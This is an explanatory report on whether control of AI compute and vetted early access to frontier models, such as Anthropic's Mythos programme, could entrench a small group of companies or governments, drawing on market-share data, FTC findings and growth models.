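# Compute access and concentration of power: can vetted-partner regimes entrench a small group?

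## What are compute, vetted access and entrenchment?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on compute, the computing power supplied by specialised chips in large data centres. A few companies and countries control most of it. Since April 2026, AI companies have released some of their strongest models first, or only, to organisations that they or the US government have approved. Supporters of this vetting say it keeps tools for breaking into computers away from criminals and hostile states. Critics worry that the approved organisations will get a lead that nobody else can close.

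In April 2026, JPMorganChase had access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic that finds and exploits software security flaws with little human help. The bank was a launch partner in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for chosen organisations. Deutsche Bank, Germany's biggest bank, apparently did not have access. Reuters reported in *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (2026) that senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no European financial institution with the model. Banks on both sides of the Atlantic run old computer systems that such a model could help to repair or break into.

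Two German banking leaders without access to the technology took different views of the restrictions. Christian Sewing, Deutsche Bank's chief executive, told journalists that everyone was trying to get access but that it was right to limit it for now. Joachim Nagel, president of the German central bank, also wanted to prevent misuse, but said that all relevant institutions should have the technology "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). Sewing was talking about security and Nagel mostly about competition, so they could both be right.

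### Chips, training and running

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and making or using one takes an enormous amount of multiplication and addition. AI chips do this faster than ordinary processors because they perform huge numbers of these calculations in parallel. Nvidia's H100, one of the best-known AI chips, cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, and a frontier project (one that aims to match or beat the most capable models of its time) needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, from the research group Epoch AI. At that price, 100,000 chips would cost $3.4 billion, excluding buildings and electricity.

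Training creates the model. Software works through a vast body of text and adjusts the model's weights a little at a time until its outputs improve. Running the model, called inference, happens afterwards, every time somebody sends a request. Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that training a recent frontier model takes around 10^26 calculations and a single response around 10^14. A training run therefore uses as much computation as a trillion responses. If a billion people each sent ten messages a day, they would receive a trillion responses in about a hundred days.

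A developer therefore needs compute to keep competing as well as to enter, and entering takes more than the 10^26 figure suggests. According to estimates Ostrovsky gives, the final training run took less than a quarter of spending on research compute at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and most of the rest went to experiments and abandoned models. A newcomer with just enough chips for the final run would have none left for the experiments needed to decide what to train.

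The supply chain for the chips can grow only as fast as its slowest stage. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates nearly all the leading-edge ones, using lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can make. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce most of the high-bandwidth memory, which is the most expensive part of a finished chip and was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. The chips then go into data centres, whose location depends mainly on where builders can get enough power. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, will need about as much electricity as Seattle and cost $32 billion to build and equip. Cloud companies then rent out the computing power. The largest of them, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers.

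### Five levels of access

A gatekeeper is a company or public body that can grant or refuse access to something others need. What it can refuse depends on how the user accesses the AI.

| Level of access | Usual gatekeeper | What the gatekeeper can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Owning chips | Chip companies; governments that license exports | The sale, a place in the queue, later repairs |
| Renting chips | Cloud companies | New capacity, a renewal, an affordable price |
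| Holding a model's weights | The model's developer | The weights themselves, the training code, the data |
| Using a model through a paid interface | The developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model | The account, or particular kinds of answer |
| Using a model before others | The developer, or a government with authority over it | Time |

Owners of chips have the most freedom because they can train or run whatever they like. Refusing to sell someone chips raises their costs more often than it stops their work. In a 2023 primer, the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, estimated that a large model built on chips from an older manufacturing generation would cost at least 33 times as much as one built on the latest. Sellers can also keep some control over equipment after delivery. The same primer describes Dutch export rules that required ASML to get government approval to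 maintain or repair certain chipmaking machines in China.

AI developers normally rent their compute, even some of the leading ones. Cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so two of the companies that decide who may use the strongest models themselves depend on others for compute. When chips are short, a cloud provider can harm a customer without cutting it off, simply by serving others first. In 2023, the AI Now Institute cited reports that Microsoft was already rationing its hardware.

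Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Developers who publish weights usually keep the training code and data, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, so recipients can run and alter the model but cannot easily rebuild it. The hardware requirements can also be demanding. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and, at one byte each, needs 2.8 terabytes of memory just to hold them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that publishing weights therefore gives people less real access than it appears to, because what a small hospital can run depends on its memory, its chips and the work of fitting the model into its systems. *Beyond Release* (2025) likewise finds barriers for users who lack the infrastructure.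 Users who have the weights but no chips still have to rent computing power from a cloud company.

With a paid interface, the model's weights stay on the developer's or a cloud company's machines, and the user sends requests and gets answers back. Researchers call the deliberate use of this arrangement "structured access". According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), it lets the developer set rules, watch for breaches and cut a user off. The developer can also withhold part of a model. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which the public can use, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use, are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology. By default, vetted customers must let Anthropic retain their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, according to the company's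 *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Early use differs from the other levels in that outsiders lose time. Delayed release is not new. OpenAI published the largest version of its GPT-2 model 264 days after announcing it. A delay matters for competition when it applies to some outsiders but not others. The exclusive window is the time between approved partners' first access to a model and its general release. For Mythos Preview, this window had no closing date, because Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the model with no plan for general release.

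Some of the organisations left waiting were important ones. The US civilian cyber defence agency, CISA, lacked the model in late April although the National Security Agency was using it, Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026). CISA got full access around the second week of June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). British banks still lacked Mythos in mid-July, Seers reported in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*. The European Union's cybersecurity agency got to test a successor, Mythos 5, only in September and after negotiations, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The developer does not always have the final say over access. In June the US government used export controls to shut off Mythos 5, even for vetted partners.

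A vetted-partner regime allows only approved organisations to obtain certain chips, computing services or AI models, even if others can pay. Such a regime can operate at any of the five levels. For example, a government runs one when it licenses chip exports to some foreign buyers and refuses others, and Anthropic ran one when it chose its Glasswing partners.

### Concentration, power and entrenchment

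Three words do most of the work in arguments about all this, and people often use them as if they were interchangeable.

- **Concentration** means that few hold a resource.
- **Power** means that the holders can make others comply, or can exclude them.
- **Entrenchment** means that the holders can keep that position. More exactly, their advantage outlasts its original justification because they can use it to keep rivals out.

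The last definition leaves out a company that stays ahead simply by continuing to make the better product.

Imagine a village with one bakery. Its bread market is as concentrated as a market can be, but the baker has little power and isn't entrenched. If the baker doubles the price, people will buy bread in the next town, and a neighbour with some savings can open a second shop by spring. Now suppose some customers fall ill, so the council starts to require a permit for selling bread and asks the baker to advise on who is fit to hold one. The permit may be a sensible response to a real problem. But the baker is entrenched if, ten years later, the hygiene problem is long gone and the village still has only one bakery because the baker keeps advising against applicants.

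Power depends on how good the alternatives are, and the early evidence on how Mythos Preview compares with its alternatives is mixed. Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program used in billions of devices. Stenberg writes on the blog page *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that curl was among the open-source projects offered the model. Stenberg signed the contract, waited for weeks, and eventually accepted an offer from someone who already had access to run the scan. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one, of low severity, and Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been mainly marketing. If every user found the same, being excluded would matter very little.

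But curl was an unusual test. Other AI tools had already prompted two to three hundred fixes to it over the previous eight to ten months, so the easy bugs were gone, and Stenberg allows that the model may do much better elsewhere. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, cites independent evaluations that rated Mythos Preview's cyber abilities substantially above those of any other model released during the period the study covers. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest Chinese models, scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. These comparisons deserve more weight than the result from one program that had already had so many bugs fixed. For a while, at least, an organisation without Mythos Preview had no equal substitute.

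A lead on a single model may last only months. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose results the same study cites, found that the leading Chinese models performed on cyber tasks like US models from four to seven months earlier. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months. A lead of that length could give its holders real power and still fall well short of entrenchment. Entrenchment is a greater concern if the lead is renewed with each new model. Anthropic has followed Mythos Preview with Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and has restricted each to vetted organisations, so a partner that stays approved keeps getting abilities that the public versions block. However, the group is no longer limited to the partners Anthropic picked in April. Anthropic added about 150 organisations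 in June, and since October security teams have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access.

Chips also become outdated. Epoch AI found that leading chips released since 2017 typically trained their last frontier model 3.9 years after release. It also estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has been doubling about every nine months since 2024. If the total stock grows at that pace, the share held by a company that stopped buying would halve every nine months, falling to a sixteenth of its original level after three years. A stockpile of today's chips therefore wouldn't entrench a company for long, but reliable priority access to the next generation might, particularly if revenue from the current generation pays for it.

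The AI Now Institute argued in 2023 that companies in control of the bottlenecks have reason to deepen their dominance by any available means, including lobbying. This is a claim about incentives, so it could be true even if the companies try to deepen their dominance and fail. Two questions remain open: whether control of compute gives its holders power over other people or just a large share of a scarce resource, and whether vetting makes that power last, whatever its effect on security.

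## Who controls the computing power behind advanced AI?

Epoch AI estimates that five US hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none. All the hyperscalers except Google rely on Nvidia chips for most of their AI compute, and Nvidia relies on TSMC to make those chips.

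### Market shares at each layer

Epoch AI publishes estimates of who owns and uses AI chips. Its researchers start from chip companies' accounts and divide the sales among buyers using financial filings, analysts' estimates and their own study of large data centres. They count chips in H100-equivalents, based on how many calculations each chip can do per second. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an Nvidia H100, so each one counts as 2.3 H100s. These are theoretical speeds, and real performance varies with the job.

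The table gives a recent figure for each layer. The chip design figure comes from *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026). The fabrication figure is rougher than the others and comes from WireScreen, which sells corporate ownership data. The location figures, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), are based on customs records and estimates of Chinese production.

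| Layer | Largest holders | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia, over 60% of computing power; Google and Amazon, most of the rest | January 2026 |
| Leading-edge AI chip fabrication | TSMC in Taiwan, about 90%; South Korea, 6%; US, 3%; China, 1% | 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, most of the supply | Late 2025 |
| Ownership of AI compute | Five US hyperscalers, 71% (Google alone, about 25%); Chinese companies, just over 5% | End of 2025 |
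| Use of AI compute | Five leading developers, about 38% | End of 2025 |
| Location of AI compute | US, 72%; China, about 10% | Deliveries since 2022, as of October 2026 |

The US share is rising and reached 78% of the compute delivered in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data. Buying is also concentrated. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue.

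China's share depends on how it is measured. It has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, 何 reports, but those chips are weaker on average, so its share of computing power is about 10%. Chinese owners have around 11% as measured by the electricity the chips draw, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. The 5% in the table is lower partly because it leaves out smuggled chips and computing power Chinese companies rent abroad.

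Smuggling could add substantially to China's computing power. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If those chips deliver as much computing power per watt as the ones OpenAI uses, they amount to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI counted only about a million for all Chinese companies at the end of 2025. The SemiAnalysis estimate came almost a year later, when the world total was much larger, so the US lead isn't in doubt, but 5% is probably too low an estimate of China's share.

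### Is ownership highly concentrated?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and a market split equally among a hundred companies scores 100. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

Nvidia's share alone puts chip design above that mark, since 60² is 3,600. TSMC's share does the same for fabrication, contributing 8,100. In memory, three companies with just 25% each would contribute 1,875 before counting any others.

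The case is less clear for ownership of installed compute. Among the big five owners, Google has about 25%, Meta has roughly 10%, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together have about 36%. For simplicity, this calculation assumes that those three have 12% each and that the owners outside China and the big five have 2% each.

| Owner | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25² | 625 |
| Meta | 10² | 100 |
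| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | 3 × 12² | 432 |
| Chinese companies, counted as one owner | 5² | 25 |
| Twelve smaller owners | 12 × 2² | 48 |
| **Total** | | **1,230** |

Ownership is not highly concentrated on this measure. The even split among Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle has little effect on this result. If one of them had 25%, as much as Google, and another had the remaining 11%, the total would still be about 1,540.

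However, not all AI compute is available for developers to rent. Meta has no cloud business, and only about half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud division. Suppose that only the four hyperscalers with clouds can supply a frontier developer. Google's 25% share of compute shrinks to 12.5% and the other three keep their 12% each, so each of the four has about a quarter of the rental market. The index is then about 2,500, well above the threshold for a highly concentrated market. If the twelve smaller owners also rent out all their chips, it falls to about 1,200.

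So it matters a lot whether smaller clouds are real substitutes for the big ones. Some are, for the largest customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent from CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud company, and Anthropic has also agreed to rent a whole data centre from SpaceX. Deals like these may already have taken the available chips by the time a university or start-up tries to rent them.

### Who uses the compute?

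Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated in May that the five best-resourced frontier developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave a figure for each developer. The shares in the last column assume that 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide.

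| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 3.8% |

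OpenAI's figure is better supported than the other big renter's. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the mix of Nvidia chips that would draw that much power, then added up the chips' speeds. As a check, it calculated how many chips OpenAI's reported cloud spending for the year, $16.3 billion, would have rented at plausible prices. The result was 1.64 million, close to the first estimate.

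Anthropic's figure is less certain because it is based on a capacity of 1.4 gigawatts, taken from a memo about Anthropic that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. Still, Epoch AI estimates that two Amazon sites probably supplied Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Anthropic was renting many other chips, so a total above a million is plausible. The computing power used by Google's and Meta's AI labs is hard to separate from that used by the rest of each company, because both companies also use large numbers of AI chips to choose which adverts and posts people see.

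The world total is uncertain too, because chips take time to install. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation took three months, 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If it took six months, only 12 million were running and the same usage would be 51%, although a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta. The five developers' share was probably less than half, but some reasonable assumptions could put it higher.

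The rest of the compute probably goes to recommendation systems, smaller developers of language models, open-weight models, and AI for images, video and biology.

OpenAI and Anthropic may come to control much of the computing power behind advanced AI. Together they had 15 to 20% of the world's total at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled that year, while the world's tripled. If both companies' computing power quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, their combined share would grow from 20% to about 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five.

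Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration. The trend has a limit, because once the two companies use most of the world's compute, they can grow only about as fast as the total, and annual spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion in 2026. Later figures fit the early part of the forecast, at least for Anthropic. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for compute and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. However, spending is an imperfect guide to capacity, particularly when rental prices are changing.

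### What does renting mean for OpenAI and Anthropic?

Some AI developers rent computing power from their competitors. Anthropic rents from Google, which develops the Gemini models, and from SpaceX, which owns xAI. The SpaceX deal covers all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than double the $6.8 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the price may include a large premium.

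Renting also affects how much the developers earn and what they can do with the chips. When Amazon or Google sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic reportedly pays the seller about half of the gross margin. These payments came to $360 million in 2025, or 8% of Anthropic's revenue. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI probably cannot redirect to research. Since April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from this service.

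But the cloud providers have also limited their own options. Google agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million of its chips and kept no right to take them back, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026), a summary of SemiAnalysis's research. SemiAnalysis argued that the deal left Google short of compute for training its own models. Amazon would struggle to replace Anthropic as a customer. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, in which case Anthropic was using around 58% of all Trainium2 capacity.

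A long contract therefore protects a developer while it lasts. The developer is most vulnerable when it needs more chips or has to renew, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded by using more suppliers. OpenAI started with Microsoft and has added Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Anthropic has added CoreWeave and SpaceX to its existing suppliers, Amazon and Google. Both companies are also reportedly interested in owning chips, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026.

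### How far behind are China's largest data centres?

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest for AI. It has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*).

Cottier and Bye, who work with Epoch AI, based their estimate on satellite images. They measured the cooling equipment on and around the buildings, estimated how much heat it could remove, and used that to work out how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were in the three buildings already running. They arrived at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. If their figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger could have from about 3% to 12% as much computing power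 as Colossus 2.

China has plenty of electricity, so power supply is not the main problem. Huawei's Ascend 910C chip is about three-quarters as fast as Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 chips are about two and a half times as fast as the H100. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 megawatts of computing capacity in operation at Huawei's Horinger site, which works out at about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. OpenAI's data centres got roughly 900 per megawatt at the end of 2025.

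US export controls have held back Huawei's chips, and memory severely limits how many it can make. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, although Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese production grows.

Two sites can't represent two countries, but Horinger seems a reasonable choice because Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese data centres likely to match or slightly exceed it. Liang reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) that China has just three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres.

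### Is compute really scarce?

A large share of computing power matters less if others can easily get more, and rental prices are one sign of whether they can. The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year rental fell from about $3 in 2023 to just over $2 during 2024, as might be expected for an ageing product. But by May 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, and Epoch AI considered OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

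At the same time, demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Emberson and Sevilla, 2026). In November, Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) still described demand for AI chips as greater than supply.

Some of the limits are physical. Manufacturers must package a processor with its memory before anyone can use it, and nearly all packaging of advanced AI chips takes place in Taiwan. A new chip factory elsewhere therefore adds little unless it comes with packaging or can get capacity at Taiwan's packaging plants. Installation, however, seems to have become faster. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that delivered hardware took about three months to start earning revenue, and by late 2025 this happened within weeks.

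Supply is also growing fast. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the quarter before. Epoch AI found that their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were also faster. Chips are also getting better at running models. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's chip capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times.

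Compute is scarce in the sense that buyers want more than they can get at last year's prices. The world has many AI chips, and the leading developers probably use fewer than half of them, but other customers have already claimed much of the rest. A company that can commit billions of dollars years ahead is in a far better position to get them than one that needs a few thousand chips next month.

A glut would make compute cheap, but ownership could still become more concentrated. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) compares AI with the railroads and warns that a crash could let the dominant companies absorb their weakened rivals unless regulators act first.

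### The market for access to models

Most businesses pay to use another company's model instead of renting chips directly, and that market also looks concentrated. Three providers handle about 88% of US businesses' use of language models through paid interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026). The figure covers models in live use and excludes trials.

The estimate comes from a 2025 report on AI in business by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Hrant Kostanyan, who cites it in the World Economic Forum article, works for Reflection, a developer of open-weight models that would benefit if customers left the closed providers. Those interests don't make the estimate wrong. If it is right, the market is highly concentrated however the three divide their 88%, because even an equal split gives an index of about 2,580.

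The figure covers only US businesses' use of language models through a paid interface in 2025. It leaves out use by companies that download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so the three providers' share of all business use is probably lower.

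## How can control of compute become power over other people?

Control of compute becomes power over other people when the owner uses it in ways they can't easily avoid. A company can own a lot of compute without having this power. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a large market share can simply mean an efficient company has won more customers. But a supplier can dictate terms to customers, a developer can use its compute to get more compute, and a government can cut off foreigners' access. Some researchers also fear that a small group with very capable AI could take over a country.

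### Supply terms

A company that sells something scarce can pressure a customer by charging that customer more, serving others first, insisting on exclusive dealing, or refusing to sell. Customers rarely see one another's contracts, so outsiders know little about how often this happens in AI.

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about the partnerships between them. According to FTC staff, the three cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in the two AI developers. The staff's report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), describes the contracts, with many details redacted.

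The developers got some discounts much larger than those the cloud companies advertised, although staff could not tell how these compared with other private deals. Even advertised discounts favour customers who can plan far ahead. Google publicly offered about 56% off some AI chips for a three-year commitment. At that rate, a developer that could commit would pay $44 million for computing power that would cost $100 million for a start-up too unsure of its future needs to do so.

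Large customers also crowded out small ones. An employee of one cloud company complained in an internal document that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers" (GPUs are the most common AI chips), and thought that steep discounts were encouraging those customers to hoard. In 2023 one of the cloud companies wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups, which needed computing power in short bursts and couldn't commit to long contracts. Some developers waited months for chips that year.

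The contracts tied the developers to their suppliers. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and built a supercomputer for OpenAI alone. Anthropic reportedly agreed to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years, so Amazon would get much of its investment back in cloud fees. At least one contract in effect stopped a developer from releasing a new model independently before offering it on its partner's cloud.

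The suppliers also learned a lot about companies they competed with. At least one cloud company could see its partner's revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on a partner's outputs. Another document described a partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". In November 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Microsoft could continue the work alone if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data."

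None of this proves that a cloud company denied a rival chips. FTC staff did not determine whether anyone had broken the law, and wrote only that a cloud company might consider limiting other developers' access. They collected documents from the five partners but from none of the start-ups that might have been harmed. Ferguson (2025) objected in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the study was quick and narrow, and Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined the statement. A simpler explanation for the start-ups' trouble in 2023 is that chips were scarce and some buyers had to wait.

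OpenAI has since added several other suppliers, which suggests that a supplier can't keep a leading developer tied to it for long. In early 2026 Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI and a deal to become the only outside cloud company distributing Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents, according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI thus left one exclusive arrangement and then granted a narrower one to a different supplier. A start-up that needs a few hundred chips for a month can't make cloud companies compete for its business in this way. The case that suppliers have power over their customers is therefore much more convincing for small customers than for large ones.

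### Anthropic's refusal to supply Windsurf

AI developers can use the same methods on companies that build products with their models. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of its supply of Claude models to Windsurf, whose coding tool let programmers choose among several developers' models. According to Windsurf's account, in Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), Windsurf had been willing to pay but got less than a week's notice. (Cognition, another AI coding company, later bought Windsurf.) Other companies that hosted Claude could not fill the gap immediately, so Windsurf removed direct access to the affected models for free users and cut the price of a competing model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, by a quarter.

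Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude days after news leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for a reported $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed that the planned purchase was the main reason, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also mentioned a shortage of compute. OpenAI's purchase then fell through, Cognition bought Windsurf instead, and by 16 July all paying Windsurf users had direct access to a newer Claude model.

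So a developer can refuse a paying customer within days because of who might own it next. Anthropic's refusal did limited damage because Windsurf could still offer Gemini, and its users could still reach Claude by buying access from Anthropic and entering their own API key. Direct supply resumed after about six weeks. A company that lost access to a model with no equal would have been in a much worse position.

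Kaplan's point about compute is hard to assess because outsiders can't tell whether a company lacks capacity or is choosing to refuse a customer. Anthropic later tightened the limits on its ordinary customers, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* suggested that a lack of capacity might be the cause. When Anthropic got access to another large cluster of chips, it doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding tool, Claude Code, for most paid plans, which fits that explanation. But a company that can't serve everyone still has to choose whom to turn away, and it can choose to turn away a competitor.

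### Reinvestment

Compute can also help its holders get more compute. A developer sells access to its models and spends the revenue on chips, or uses its chips to improve the models, which then attract more customers. If a large developer gains proportionally more from each cycle than a small one, an early lead will grow.

Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain in *Concentrating Intelligence* that larger developers have an advantage because training a model is a large one-time cost, while serving each extra customer costs fairly little. The compute to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost an estimated $130 million, which would be $130 per customer for a developer with a million customers but only $13 for one with ten million. The bigger company can undercut the smaller one, or charge the same and spend the difference on a better model. One model can also check code, plan a holiday and edit a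 letter, so each new use helps to pay the training cost.

Compute also makes up for shortages of other things a developer needs. Good training text is running out, but developers can use their existing models to generate more. Skilled researchers are scarce too, and they generally prefer to work where they can run large experiments.

In an earlier version of this analysis, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) found that the market for the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly, meaning that one producer can supply everybody more cheaply than several can. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of all other models. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. On a leaderboard based on users' votes, the top model's expected win rate against the fourth-ranked one was only about 58%. xAI had reached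 third place within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra still thought that the market might become more concentrated, but they now described competition as fierce.

Fierce competition weakens the link between compute and revenue. OpenAI cut the cost per unit of GPT-4's output by 92% in under 20 months, and many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. A company that sells at cost has no profit to spend on chips, so it has to raise the money from investors, who can also back a newcomer.

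Leading AI developers can try to limit their rivals' funding. In October 2024 OpenAI insisted that investors in its new funding round, including the chip company Nvidia, not invest in its rivals, although Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic about a year later. Large companies can also absorb challengers. Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI in a deal that included $650 million for a licence to its technology. *AI monopolies*, the journal Economic Policy's summary of Korinek and Vipra's work, warns that AI developers will have growing reason to combine with suppliers of chips and data. A developer that owned its chip supplier could make its rivals wait longest for chips.

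### How much does an early lead grow?

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement is about. The numbers are made up for illustration and are not a forecast. A large developer starts with 4 units of compute and a small one starts with 1. Each developer's compute, K, grows every year at the rate

0.5 × K^(a−1)

The number a measures how much size helps. If a is 1, then K^(a−1) is 1, so both developers grow by 50% a year and the large one stays four times as big. If a is 1.2, the large developer's growth rate is 0.5 × 4^0.2, or about 66%. In a year, it grows from 4 units to about 6.6 while the small one grows from 1 to 1.5, so the ratio rises to about 4.4. If a is 0.8, the large developer grows by about 38%, and the ratio falls to about 3.7.

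| Value of a | Large developer's growth in the first year | Ratio after one year | Ratio after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 66% | 4.4 | 7.8 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 38% | 3.7 | 2.8 |

Small differences in *a* have large effects over time. But even when *a* is 0.8, the small developer catches up slowly. After five years it has about 6 units and the large developer has about 17, so the gap between them has grown from 3 units to 11, although the ratio has shrunk.

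People who disagree about whether a lead in compute will last mostly disagree about the value of *a*. Bulk discounts would raise it, as would the appeal of large clusters to talented researchers. Price wars would lower it, and so would a general shortage of chips or electricity, because doubling a huge stock of compute takes far more of both than doubling a small one. Copying also lowers it, because rivals use discoveries that the leader paid for.

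AI systems that do AI research could have a larger effect than any of these. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report mainly about seizures of political power, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that once AI can automate AI research, progress may speed up so much that the first company to do this quickly leaves its competitors far behind. The company would use its chips to run AI researchers, whose work would make those chips more productive.

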